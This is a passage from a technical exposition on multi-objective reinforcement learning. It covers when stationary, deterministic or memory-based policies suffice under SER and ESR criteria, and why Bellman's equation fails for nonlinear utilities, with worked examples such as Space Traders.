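The obvious way to imitate the mixture is to toss a fair coin at each planet to choose between teleportation and the indirect route. This produces the plans TT, TI, IT and II equally often, with an expected return vector of about (0.8556, −10.625). The trader succeeds less often than under the mixture and takes slightly less time.

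The coin gives the wrong probability of teleporting from planet B. Out of 1,000 episodes of the mixture, 500 begin with teleportation, and 75 of these fail on the way. The other 425 ships reach B and teleport again. All 500 ships on the indirect route reach B and continue by the indirect route. So 425 of the 925 ships that reach B teleport from there, and the right probability is 425/925, or about 0.459.

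| | Even mixture of TT and II | Fair coin at both planets | Corrected coin at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| d(A, Teleport) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| d(A, Indirect) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| d(B, Teleport) | 0.425 | 0.4625 | 0.425 |
| d(B, Indirect) | 0.5 | 0.4625 | 0.5 |
| Expected return vector | (0.86125, −11) | (0.8556, −10.625) | (0.86125, −11) |

The same counting works when the transition probabilities are unknown. One can run the mixture many times, record how often it takes each action in each state, and use the relative frequencies in each state as the new policy's action probabilities. In a discounted problem, a visit at step t has weight γᵗ.

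The correction is small here because almost as many ships reach B under one plan as under the other, but it can be large when an agent returns to the same state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can stay in a state or leave it for good. Its expected discounted number of visits is 10 if it always stays and 1 if it leaves at once. An even mixture of the two averages 5.5 discounted visits, and the agent chooses to stay on 5 of them, so the equivalent stationary policy stays with probability 5/5.5 = 10/11. Flipping a fair coin at every visit is instead equivalent to a mixture in which the agent always stays in only one episode in eleven.

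Lu and colleagues derive the general rule for two policies that differ in a single state. As the agent shifts probability there from one policy's action to the other's, its return vector moves along the straight line between the two policies' vectors, but not at an even rate. If the policies visit the state d₁ and d₂ times, choosing the first one's action with probability α is equivalent to a mixture that uses the first policy in a share

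β = αd₂ / (αd₂ + (1 − α)d₁)

of episodes. Putting d₁ = 10, d₂ = 1 and α = ½ into this formula gives the 1/11 above.

Li and colleagues show that if two policies differ in more than one state, blending their action probabilities almost always takes the expected return vector off the straight line between the two policies' vectors. TT and II differ at both planets. A mixture that chooses between them once per episode, with the same success probability as the fair coin (0.8556), would take about 10.55 units of time, so the fair coin is slightly slower than necessary.

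Errors of this kind matter less along an edge of the achievable set. The policies at the two ends of an edge maximise the same weighted sum, and so does any policy that chooses randomly between their actions. An agent that uses the wrong probabilities therefore stays on the edge but reaches the wrong point. The trader's best mixture, of TI and II, needs no correction because its only random choice is at planet A, which every episode visits exactly once.

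### Episodes without discounting

The proof above does not apply directly to Space Traders, which has no discounting, but the theorem also holds for γ = 1 if the expected number of steps under π is finite. π̄ then cannot get trapped among the states that π visits, because π would have had to visit them infinitely many times, so the flow equations again have only one solution. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* shows that randomised stationary policies are also sufficient for a constrained problem that need not end.

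An episode that stops after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent happens to be, is different. The equivalent policy may then have to depend on the time step t:

π̄ₜ(a | s) = P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) / P(sₜ = s).

The proof is by induction on the time step. Both policies start from the same state distribution. If both have the same probability of being in each state at step t, they have the same probability of taking each action there, and so the same probability of being in each state at step t + 1.

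A small example shows why the time step can matter. An agent can work, which earns (1, 0) and leaves it in the same state, or exit, which earns (0, 1) and ends the episode. The episode lasts at most two steps. Working first and then exiting earns (1, 1). A stationary policy that works with probability p earns (p + p², 1 − p²) on average. The second entry is 1 only if the agent never works, which makes the first entry 0. So no stationary policy can average (1, 1), but a policy that knows the time step can do so without remembering anything else.

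### Whether the agent must remember its rewards

The literature disagrees on whether an SER agent needs to track its accrued reward, the total it has collected so far in the episode. Mertens and colleagues say that with a nonlinear utility the state must include this total under both ESR and SER. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* argues that non-stationary policies, which can use the accrued reward, are fairer than stationary ones. But the theorem that Li and colleagues cite implies that stationary policies attain every achievable vector.

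Mertens and colleagues are right under ESR, because the utility applies to each episode's total, so the best next action can depend on how much of each reward the agent already has. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) therefore derives a version of Bellman's equation for ESR that includes both the time and the accrued reward.

Under SER, an agent that may randomise does not need to remember past rewards, so the claim is too strong. In the toxicity example, a policy that depends only on the day and the current assignment of workers can give each worker the same expected dose as any policy that depends on past doses. Mertens and colleagues add in a footnote that their criteria generally require both memory and stochastic policies, but under SER a stochastic policy is enough without memory of past rewards.

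The fairness paper illustrates its claim with an agent that has earned (10, 0) and must choose between a final reward of (0, 10) and one of (5, 5). The agent's utility is the generalised Gini function, with a weight of 0.8 on the worse objective and 0.2 on the better one. If only the final reward counts, (5, 5) is better, scoring 5 against 2 for (0, 10). But over the whole episode, choosing (0, 10) gives a total of (10, 10), which scores 10, while choosing (5, 5) gives (15, 5), which scores 7, so the agent should take (0, 10).

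This shows that the agent should count past rewards when it compares plans, but not that it has to remember them. If every episode reaches the decision with (10, 0) already collected, the stationary policy that always takes (0, 10) achieves the best total.

Memory can matter if episodes reach the same state with different pasts. Suppose that, by chance, half the episodes arrive with a return of (10, 0) and half with (0, 10), and the final action adds either (10, 0) or (0, 10). An agent with memory can always pick the reward it lacks, while an agent without memory must either take the same action every time or choose at random.

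| Policy at the final choice | Expected return vector | SER score | ESR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (0, 10), no memory | (5, 15) | 7 | 7 |
| Fair coin, no memory | (10, 10) | 10 | 7 |
| Whichever reward is missing | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |

Under ESR, only the agent with memory scores 10. Under SER, the agent with the coin also scores 10. If the agent is not allowed to randomise, memory raises its SER score from 7 to 10. The claim that SER requires memory can therefore be correct for deterministic policies, which the next section covers.

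The fairness paper's Proposition 4.2 does not settle the matter. Its wording says that some non-stationary policy has a higher welfare score than any stationary policy, but its formula only has "≥", which is true by definition if a non-stationary policy is allowed to ignore the history. The proof divides an episode into an early and a late part, and assumes that a stationary policy's late actions maximise the utility of the late rewards alone. That is a poor way to choose a stationary policy, and the agent is free to choose a better one. With discounting, a fixed start and random choices, the two sides of the inequality are always equal.

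Accrued rewards are not always sufficient either. Vamplew and colleagues point out that these rewards describe only the branch the current episode has followed, whereas the SER score also depends on the branches it might have followed. An agent may also know that a good stationary policy exists without knowing how to find one.

### Where stationary policies fall short

The equivalence can fail if the agent cares about its long-run average reward and the process has several closed classes, which are groups of states that it never leaves once it enters. Suppose the agent starts in state X, which gives a reward of (1, 0) at every step. It can stay there or move permanently to state Y, which gives (0, 1) at every step. A mixture that stays in half of its episodes and moves in the other half has an average reward of (½, ½). A stationary policy that moves with any positive probability eventually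 reaches Y and averages (0, 1), and one that never moves averages (1, 0), so no stationary policy gives an average between the two.

Discounting hides this problem for any γ below 1, because a stationary policy can then match the mixture by moving with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) at each step. This probability is about 1% for γ = 0.99 and 0.1% for γ = 0.999. It approaches zero as γ approaches 1, but a policy that moves with probability zero never moves, so it does not match the mixture.

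The agent can solve the problem by tossing a coin at the first step and never moving after that, but this policy depends on time. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* reaches the same conclusion for constrained problems in general. Choosing a policy once, at the start, still works in many such cases. For average rewards in continuous time, Guo and Zhang show that, under suitable conditions, a problem with N constraints has an optimal mixture of at most N + 1 deterministic stationary policies. In finite problems where every policy leads to a single closed class, stationary policies are again enough, because the process cannot settle in different closed classes in different episodes.

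The objectives must also share a discount factor. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes this condition in its result that stationary random policies suffice for Pareto optimality. Suppose an agent chooses at every step between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a discount factor of 0.9 for the first objective and 0.5 for the second. Tossing a fair coin at each step gives an expected return of (5, 1). Choosing (0, 1) at the first step and (1, 0) at every later step gives (9, 1), because the second objective is discounted so quickly that the agent should collect its reward early. A policy has a separate occupancy measure for each discount factor, and one stationary policy may not be able to match both measures of a policy that changes over time.

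The starting distribution matters because the counts d(s, a) depend on it. The corrected policy in Space Traders teleports from B with probability 0.459 because some ships fail before reaching B. If episodes began at B, the even mixture of TT and II would teleport from there with probability ½, and the corrected policy would no longer match it.

The best policy can also depend on the starting state. Lu and colleagues give an example with two states, s₀ and s₁, and a discount factor γ of 0.5. Whatever action the agent takes, it is equally likely to stay in its current state or switch to the other. It can earn (1, 5) or (5, 1) in s₀, and (10, 1) or (5, 2) in s₁. With the utility log v₁ + log v₂, an agent that starts in s₀ should choose (1, 5) with probability 7/8 in s₀ and always choose (10, 1) in s₁, for an expected return of (7.25, 7.25). An agent that starts in s₁ should always choose (1,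 5) in s₀ and (10, 1) in s₁, for an expected return of (15.5, 4).

Both policies are Pareto-optimal from either start. Lu and colleagues prove that in ergodic problems, where the process keeps returning to every state, a policy that is Pareto-optimal from one start is Pareto-optimal from all of them. Pareto optimality then no longer depends on the start in the way Roijers and colleagues describe, but the policy that maximises the nonlinear utility still differs for each start.

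Trying to satisfy every start with one policy also has a drawback, because a change that helps from one start can hurt from another. In the same example, an agent that chooses evenly in both states has an expected return of (8.25, 5.25) from s₀. If it raises the probability of (1, 5) to 0.6 and that of (10, 1) to 1, its expected return from s₀ improves to (8.9, 5.6). But the same change lowers the second objective from 3.75 to 3.2 when the agent starts in s₁. Lu and colleagues show that no change improves both objectives from both starts, although for each start, some changes improve both objectives from that start alone.

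If the starting state is drawn from a fixed distribution and the utility applies to the expected return averaged over all starting states, one stationary policy is enough. If the utility applies separately to each starting state, the agent can use a different stationary policy for each and only has to remember where it started.

### Equal averages, different episodes

Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same SER score, but their individual episodes may be very different. The occupancy measure records how often the agent takes each action, but not which actions occur together in one episode.

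In Space Traders, the even mixture of TT and II takes 22 units of time in half of its episodes and none in the other half. The corrected stationary policy can also combine the two routes in one episode, so it takes 0, 10, 12 or 22 units, with probabilities of about 0.27, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.27. Both average 11 units, but the standard deviation is 11 for the mixture and about 8.1 for the stationary policy. If a customer pays only for a successful return within 15 units, the mixture earns the payment in 36% of episodes and the stationary policy in 59%.

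Conversion can also make returns vary more between episodes. In the example with two pasts, the agent with memory ends every episode at (10, 10). Its stationary equivalent tosses a coin, so half of its episodes end at (20, 0) or (0, 20). A user who averages over only a few episodes, or who dislikes variation, has a reason to prefer the agent with memory even though both have the same SER score.

The equivalence also applies to the distribution of returns if we add the time step and the accrued reward to the state. In an episode of fixed length, the occupancy measure of this enlarged problem includes the probability of every possible final total. A policy that depends only on the current state, the time and the accrued reward can therefore match any other policy's distribution of returns, and so its ESR score.

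## The best policy when randomisation is forbidden

In the three-action example, a ban on randomising rules out the even mix, (5, 5), and leaves (4, 4) as the best choice.

Users may forbid randomisation for several reasons. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, argues that deterministic policies are easier to predict and implement, and gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, add that random choices make faults hard to reproduce, and that manufacturers want every unit of a product to have the same design. An auditor can check a deterministic decision by rerunning the policy on the same record. A public office may also have to treat people in the same situation alike.

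These reasons do not all rule out the same policies. A policy that uses a pseudo-random number generator with a published seed would satisfy the auditor, because anyone can reproduce its choices. Such a policy is in effect deterministic but depends on the time step, so two patients in the same condition could still receive different treatments if they arrived on different days. Treating them equally requires a policy that is stationary as well as deterministic.

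If the problem has finitely many states and actions, deterministic stationary policies attain only finitely many of the expected return vectors that randomised policies can achieve. Deterministic policies that may also depend on time or on the history of the episode can attain more of these vectors, and occasionally all of them.

### Alternating between two actions

Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that White published in 1982. It has one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step, forever. Each of the three deterministic stationary policies repeats a single action, and none of them dominates another. The policy that repeats the third action has a return of (1/(1 − γ), 1/(1 − γ)).

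Suppose the agent instead alternates between the first two actions, starting with the first. It earns 3 on the first objective at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and 3 on the second objective at the steps between. Its return is

(3 + 3γ² + 3γ⁴ + …, 3γ + 3γ³ + 3γ⁵ + …) = (3/(1 − γ²), 3γ/(1 − γ²)).

The first entry is always larger than 1/(1 − γ). The second is larger if 3γ > 1 + γ, which means γ > ½. Above that value, alternating is better than the third action on both objectives.

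| Policy at γ = 0.9 | Expected return vector | Product of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | (30, 0) | 0 |
| Always the third action | (10, 10) | 100 |
| Alternate the first two | (15.79, 14.21) | 224.4 |
| Fair coin between the first two at every step | (15, 15) | 225 |

Alternating does almost as well here as flipping a coin. It falls slightly short because the first action always comes one step earlier, so its rewards are discounted less.

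The threshold of ½ applies only to alternation. If the agent takes the first action once and the second from then on, its return is (3, 3γ/(1 − γ)), which beats always taking the third action on both objectives for any γ between ⅓ and ⅔. When γ is below ⅓, no policy dominates always taking the third action. A policy that starts with the first action can earn at most 3γ/(1 − γ) on the second objective, which is less than the 1/(1 − γ) earned by always taking the third. The same holds with the objectives swapped if the policy starts with the second action. A dominating policy would therefore have to start with the third action, and the same argument applies at every later step.

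### Which vectors a fixed sequence can reach

Alternation is only one of infinitely many sequences. Let x be the sum of γᵗ over the steps t at which the agent takes the first action, and suppose it takes the second action at all other steps. The weights of all steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the return is

(3x, 3/(1 − γ) − 3x).

Every such sequence gives a point on the segment between the returns of the first two actions. Together, the sequences cover the whole segment if x can take every value from 0 to 1/(1 − γ).

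This is possible whenever γ is at least ½. To reach a target x, the agent keeps a balance b, which starts at x. If b is at least γᵗ at step t, the agent takes the first action and subtracts γᵗ from b. Otherwise it takes the second action and leaves b alone. The method works if b never exceeds γᵗ/(1 − γ), the total weight of the steps from t onwards. This holds at the start. If the agent subtracts γᵗ, the new balance is at most γᵗ/(1 − γ) − γᵗ = γᵗ⁺¹/(1 − γ). If it leaves b alone, b is below γᵗ, and γᵗ is at most γᵗ⁺¹/(1 − γ) exactly when γ ≥ ½. The limit shrinks to zero, so b does too, and the chosen weights add up to x.

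For example, the fair coin's return of (15, 15) at γ = 0.9 corresponds to x = 5. The method selects the first action at steps 0 to 5, the second at steps 6 to 10, the first at step 11, and then the second until step 71. Even if the agent never took the first action again after step 11, its return would be (14.998, 15.002). The sequence also gives the same return in every episode, whereas the coin's return on each objective has a standard deviation of about 3.4. A user who bans randomising in a deterministic environment therefore no longer has to choose between SER and ESR.

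If γ is below ½, the segment has gaps. Taking the first action at step 0 makes x at least 1, while postponing it makes x at most γ/(1 − γ), which is less than 1, so no sequence gives a value in between. The same happens at each later step, so every remaining piece has its own gap. At γ = ⅓, the attainable values of x form a scaled Cantor set, which is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1.5 after repeatedly removing the middle third of every piece.

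At γ = 0.4, the fair coin gives an average return of (2.5, 2.5), which lies in the largest gap. Using the third action doesn't help reach this point, because that action earns a total of only 2 per step instead of 3. The deterministic policies that maximise the product of the returns give (3, 2) or (2, 3), with a product of 6, compared with 6.25 for the fair coin.

Mathematicians call these sums expansions of a number in base β = 1/γ with the digits 0 and 1, and *Reachability problems for PAMs* (2015) studies them as the paths of piecewise affine maps. When γ is below ½, it can be hard even to decide whether a given vector is attainable. *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025) solves this problem for sequences that end or eventually repeat, and for certain discount factors, including every γ = 1/n, but only partly solves the general problem.

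White's example is unusually favourable to deterministic policies because the agent can switch actions at any step without changing the state. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) gives a problem, also with a deterministic environment, that has infinitely many deterministic policies, but they attain only scattered points such as (4, 1), (3.25, 1.5) and (2.69, 1.75). The full achievable set is again the convex hull of the points that deterministic policies attain, but here the agent must randomise to reach the vectors between them.

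### What kind of solution to look for

Roijers and colleagues include White's example in a taxonomy that sorts problems by the utility function, whether the agent may randomise, and whether the user needs one policy or a set to choose from. The user needs a set if the exact utility function is unknown during planning. For a linear utility, deterministic stationary policies are always enough. The taxonomy's other four cells cover utilities that increase with each objective but may be nonlinear.

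| | Only deterministic policies | Stochastic policies allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, utility known | One deterministic non-stationary policy | One mixture of two or more deterministic stationary policies |
| Several policies, utility not yet known | Pareto coverage set of deterministic non-stationary policies | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |

For every allowed policy, a Pareto coverage set contains one that dominates it or has the same expected return vector. A convex coverage set only has to contain an optimal policy for each weighted sum of the objectives, so it is often much smaller. Roijers and colleagues conclude that the Pareto front, the most common solution concept in the field, is necessary in only one of these cells, the one for several deterministic policies. If the utility is linear or the agent may randomise, a convex coverage set is enough.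 If the user needs one deterministic policy for a known nonlinear utility, the agent does not have to find the whole front, but a convex coverage set may not contain the best policy, as DI in Space Traders shows.

The cells describe what may be necessary, though not every problem needs it. For example, with a known utility, the best mixture may consist of a single policy, and the best deterministic policy may be stationary. "Non-stationary" must include policies that depend on past rewards as well as on time.

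### Chance events as a substitute for a coin

Roijers and colleagues illustrate the role of past rewards with an example in which utility is the smaller of the two returns. Before its last decision, an agent has collected either (3, 3) or (5, 0). It then chooses between a final reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5). They recommend (4, 4) after (3, 3) and (0, 5) after (5, 0). If (3, 3) and (5, 0) are equally likely, the options compare as follows.

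| Final choice | Expected return vector | SER score | ESR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (4, 4) | (8, 5.5) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Always (0, 5) | (4, 6.5) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) after (3, 3), (0, 5) after (5, 0) | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 5) after (3, 3), (4, 4) after (5, 0) | (6, 6) | 6 | 3.5 |
| Fair coin | (6, 6) | 6 | 4.75 |

As in the earlier example with two pasts, only ESR requires the agent to match its action to its past. Under SER, the reverse rule works just as well, because the agent needs the past only as an event with probability ½ to use in place of a coin.

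For this to work, the event must occur before the decision, and the agent must observe it and remember it until it decides. Space Traders fails the first condition because the best mixture requires a random choice at planet A, before anything has happened. At planet B, the agent knows only which route it took and that it survived, since a failure would have ended the episode. Memory therefore adds nothing to the nine deterministic policies, and DI remains the best of them.

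The available events must also have suitable probabilities. The ideal mixture takes the indirect route out in 20% of episodes and teleports in the rest. If the trader could observe two independent fair events before departure, such as whether each of two unrelated ships had arrived on an even-numbered day, the smallest sufficient share for the indirect route would be ¼, and the mean travel time would be 11.875. With five such events, the share could be 7/32 and the time would be about 11.45. The ideal mixture takes 11.2, and DI takes 14.5.

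Using events in this way can require a lot of memory. In an example from Delgrange and colleagues, the agent should reach one goal with probability ½ᵏ and another goal otherwise. An agent that may randomise needs just one suitably biased choice. A deterministic agent can use a repeated fair event in the environment instead, but it has to count to k, so the memory it needs grows without limit as k grows.

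The difficulty with probabilities disappears if the state is random and continuous. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, call a problem atomless if each individual state has zero probability of being the starting state or the next state. They prove that in atomless discounted problems with bounded rewards and a fixed starting distribution, for every policy there is a deterministic stationary policy with the same expected return vector. Banning randomisation therefore doesn't reduce the utility that can be achieved under SER, whatever the utility function.

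The simplest case is a trader that observes the temperature before leaving. If the temperature has a continuous distribution, the trader can choose a threshold that the temperature falls below in exactly 20% of episodes, and take the indirect route out in those episodes. The theorem also covers problems in which the state affects the rewards and what happens next, which makes the proof much harder. Suppose an agent follows one deterministic policy in states below a threshold and another in states above it. As the threshold moves, the expected return changes continuously from one policy's return to the other's, because each individual state has probability zero. With one objective, the expected return must therefore pass through every value in between, but with several it may follow a curve instead of a straight line. Feinberg and Piunovskiy use induction on the number of objectives to show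 that deterministic policies also reach the points off the curve.

*On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) gives two new proofs of the theorem for more general state spaces. It also shows that without the atomless condition, "chattering" stationary policies, which randomise among finitely many actions in each state, suffice.

Real sensors have limited precision, so a deterministic agent can only approximate the theorem's result, though often closely. More seriously, using fine detail in observations as a substitute for randomness may defeat the purpose of the ban. If a hospital chose treatments by the third decimal of a patient's temperature, its policy would be deterministic and reproducible, but patients would have the same complaint as if it had tossed a coin.

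### The difficulty of finding the best deterministic policy

Finding the best policy is also harder when only deterministic policies are allowed. Linear programming can solve problems with thresholds on expected returns in polynomial time if policies may be stochastic. But Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether a deterministic stationary policy can reach given values on two objectives is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

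The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target. Take the numbers 4, 7, 9 and 10, which total 30. The environment sends the agent to one of four states with probabilities 4/30, 7/30, 9/30 and 10/30, and in each state the agent chooses between two goals. The probability of reaching the first goal is the sum of the numbers for which the agent chose it, divided by 30. A deterministic policy can therefore reach each goal with probability ½ only if some of the numbers add up to 15.

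No split is even. The closest is 14 and 16, while an agent with a fair coin reaches each goal exactly half the time. Memory would not help, because the agent makes only one decision and its state already contains everything that has happened. A smooth, concave utility does not make the problem easier either. With log v₁ + log v₂, the best deterministic policy scores log ¼ if an even split exists and less otherwise, so finding the best score would determine whether the numbers can be split evenly.

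The same difficulty appears in discounted problems, a result that Delgrange and colleagues credit to a 2006 paper by Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger. For problems with a constraint on expected cost, McMahan traces it to Feinberg's 2000 paper on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network once.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical problems are easier. One approach, which McMahan traces to Dolgov and Durfee (2005), is mixed-integer linear programming, where some unknowns must be whole numbers. Delgrange and colleagues use the flow equations for the occupancy measure and add a variable for each action in each state, equal to 1 if the policy takes that action and 0 otherwise. The occupancy of an action can be positive only if its variable is 1, and exactly one variable per state must equal 1.

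The 13 benchmark problems used to test the method included many with more than 10^10,000 deterministic stationary policies. The method approximated the Pareto front of a drone-control problem with about 200,000 states in under seven minutes. However, it took 34 minutes on a scheduling problem with only 117 states and failed to finish another benchmark within two hours. In a further test, allowing the policy to switch once between two memory states noticeably improved the attainable trade-offs.

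McMahan instead looks for an almost optimal policy. The task is to maximise expected reward over a fixed number of steps while keeping expected cost within a budget, using a deterministic policy that may depend on history. The trader's goal has this form, with the probability of failure as the cost and a budget of 0.12. Working backwards from the last step does not solve such problems, because the cost allowed in one branch depends on the cost incurred in the others.

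McMahan's method instead gives the agent a demand, the expected reward it still has to earn. At each step, the agent chooses an action and sets a new demand for every possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of the new demands is at least the current demand. Among the choices that satisfy this condition, it picks the one with the lowest expected cost. The demand plays the same role as the balance in White's example. Different chance events can lead to different demands, so the agent can also use these events in place of a coin.

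The algorithm rounds the possible demands to a grid because there can be far too many to consider. The resulting policy stays within the budget, and its expected reward is within ε of the best possible. With H steps, S states, A actions and rewards of size at most r, the running time is at most proportional to H⁷S⁵Ar³/ε³. This is polynomial if r is not too large, and the algorithm settles a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. But for ten steps, ten states, three actions, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3 × 10¹⁵, so the basic algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest.

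With two objectives and a continuous increasing utility, one can run such an algorithm with a range of thresholds on one objective and keep the policy with the highest utility. A third objective would require two constraints. McMahan points out that even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies two such constraints is NP-hard, and leaves open which special cases allow an efficient approximation.

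## Why Bellman's equation fails and what survives of it

With a single objective, an agent does not have to search through whole policies. It can find the best action one state at a time with Bellman's optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ].

V*(s) is the largest expected return available from state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The quantity in brackets is the action value, Q(s, a). Dynamic programming computes action values from a known model, and value-based learning methods such as Q-learning estimate them from experience. In both cases, the agent then takes the action with the largest value in each state.

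### Two properties behind the equation

The equation relies on two properties. First, returns add up, so the return from s is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state. Second, the best continuation from a state does not depend on how likely the agent was to reach that state or what it would have done elsewhere. This holds because the bracketed sum increases with each V*(s′), so the agent can maximise the return from every next state separately and still get the largest total.

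Under SER, return vectors are still additive, but their utilities are not. Roijers and colleagues show this with a version of the Tchebycheff function that halves each objective's shortfall from a target of 3. The utility is the negative of the larger halved shortfall, minus 1% of the sum of both. An agent that earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0) has a total of (3, 3) and a utility of 0. If the agent scores the two rewards separately, each has a utility of −1.515, for a sum of −3.03.

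An agent can fix this by keeping track of its accrued reward. Kim and colleagues replace the reward at each step with the change in the utility of the running total. In the example, the agent receives −1.515 for the first reward and +1.515 for the second, which correctly add up to 0. Bellman's equation then holds on a larger state that includes the accrued reward. This method maximises the average utility of an episode, E[u(G)], so it solves the ESR problem but not the SER problem.

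The second property fails under SER because u applies to an average over next states. The agent could maximise each term of that average separately only if every next state had a single best vector. When the available vectors involve trade-offs between objectives, the best choice at one state depends on the vectors chosen at the others. As Kim and colleagues put it, the marginal contribution of an action depends on the expected return vector of the whole policy.

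Csaba Szepesvári gives a small example in his essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). Each episode starts in a left or a right state, and only the first step counts. In the right state, the agent always earns (1, 1). In the left state, it can stay and earn (0, 0), or move and earn (1, −1). The goal is to maximise the average of the first objective while keeping the average of the second at zero or above.

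If every episode starts on the left, the agent must never move. If 60% of episodes start there, it should move two thirds of the time, and if half or fewer do, it should always move. The left state offers the same two options in all three cases, which differ only in the share of episodes that start elsewhere.

### A choice that depends on another branch

*Model-Lite Planning* (Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati) gives an example in which every episode starts in the same state. An opening action costs 1 and leads to a rare branch with probability 0.2 or a common branch with probability 0.8. On the rare branch, the agent can follow a thorough sub-plan, which always succeeds at an expected cost of 50, or a cheap one, which succeeds half the time at a cost of 10. On the common branch, it can try, which succeeds with probability 0.75 at a cost of 30, or give up at no further cost.

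| Rare branch | Common branch | Expected cost | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Try | 1 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 35 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8 |
| Cheap | Try | 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 27 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7 |
| Thorough | Give up | 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11 | 0.2 |
| Cheap | Give up | 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 | 0.1 |

Vamplew and colleagues use this example to explain a failure in reinforcement learning. The agent has to succeed with probability at least 0.6, at the lowest expected cost. In the rare branch, the lower-cost sub-plan succeeds only half the time. If the agent applies the requirement to each branch separately, it rejects this sub-plan and its expected cost is 35. The best deterministic plan accepts the sub-plan and has an expected cost of 27. Its overall success rate is still 0.7, because the rare branch makes up only a fifth of episodes.

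Vamplew and colleagues describe the plan that costs 35 as the ESR solution. Strictly, ESR would apply the utility to the success or failure of each episode, and no plan in the table guarantees success. The costlier plan comes from applying a requirement on the average outcome to each branch separately.

Changing only the common branch can also change the right choice on the rare branch. Suppose trying succeeded with probability 0.6 instead of 0.75. The cheap sub-plan would then give an overall success rate of 0.58, so the agent would need the thorough one. If the two branches swapped probabilities, the best plan would use the thorough sub-plan on one branch and give up on the other, at a cost of 41. That would reverse both original choices, although the four sub-plans would be unchanged.

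### A value-based learner on Space Traders

The same problem arises when a learner compares action values with a nonlinear rule. A common choice for goals like the trader's is thresholded lexicographic ordering, which Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed in 1998. *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) defines the rule formally. Every objective except the last has a threshold. The agent caps each action's value on the first objective at the threshold and prefers the action with the highest capped value. If several actions tie, for example because they all meet the threshold, it compares them on the next objective.

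In Space Traders, the first objective is the probability of success, with a threshold of 0.88, and the second is negative travel time. Vamplew and colleagues trace the learner's behavior starting from planet B.

| Action values | Indirect | Direct | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| At B | (1, −10) | (0.9, −7.9) | (0.85, 0) |
| At A, given the direct route from B | (0.9, −19.9) | (0.81, −12.61) | (0.765, −6.715) |

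At B, teleportation falls short of the 0.88 threshold. The other two routes meet it, and the learner chooses the direct one because it is faster. This choice determines the action values at A, where only the indirect route now reaches 0.88. The learner therefore settles on ID, with an expected return vector of (0.9, −19.9). But DI, which uses the same two routes in the opposite order, dominates it with (0.9, −14.5).

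The user wants a success rate of 0.88 from A, so it is a mistake to require 0.88 from B onwards regardless of how the ship got there. A ship that takes the direct route out reaches B with probability 0.9, so the return leg has to succeed with probability 0.88/0.9, or about 0.978. Only the indirect route is that safe. The indirect route out never fails, so 0.88 is the correct requirement after it. After teleporting out, the return leg would need a success rate above 1, so no return route is good enough.

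Changing the threshold does not help if the learner uses the same one at both planets. It learns II with a threshold above 0.9, and ID with one from just above 0.85 up to 0.9. As the threshold falls further, it learns IT, then DT, then TT. No threshold leads to DI or TI, although DI dominates ID and TI dominates IT.

Dornheim repeats a condition from earlier work under which thresholded ordering is supposed to apply. The problem must have a finite horizon, and the constrained rewards must be zero except at the end of an episode. Space Traders meets this condition, since it has two steps and the agent earns its reward for success only on returning to A. The condition is adequate in a deterministic environment, because a constrained reward that arrives only at the end then has the same expected value at every state along the route. Testing that value at any of these states is equivalent to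 testing it at the start. Random failures break this equivalence, as with DD, whose success rate is 0.9 from B but 0.81 from A.

### Why accrued rewards do not help

Knowing what it has already collected does not help the learner here. In the standard method, the agent adds its accrued reward vector to the value of each action and chooses the action whose total has the highest utility. A ship that reaches B has accrued (0, −12), (0, −6) or (0, 0), depending on its route out, and it adds that vector to all three options. The first entry is always zero, so the same routes meet the threshold, and the second adds the same travel time to each option. The ship therefore takes the direct route back whichever way it came.

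In this problem, the accrued time even reveals which route the ship took. An agent with this information could follow the rule "return by the indirect route if 6 units have passed", but the method for choosing actions gives it no reason to adopt this rule, because information about the ships that failed on the way out is missing. A ship at B is one of the 90% that survived the direct route, and its accrued reward does not reflect the other 10%.

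The branching example shows the same problem more clearly. The agent has accrued a cost of 1 whether it reaches the rare branch or the common one. To choose correctly on either branch, it needs to know the probability of each branch and how often its plan for the other branch succeeds. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that learning methods that choose actions from local values alone may fail to find the best SER policy whenever the utility is nonlinear and transitions are random.

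### What still holds for a fixed policy

Bellman's equation has a simpler version that evaluates a given policy without trying to improve it. For a stationary policy π, let **v**(s) be the expected return vector from state s. Then

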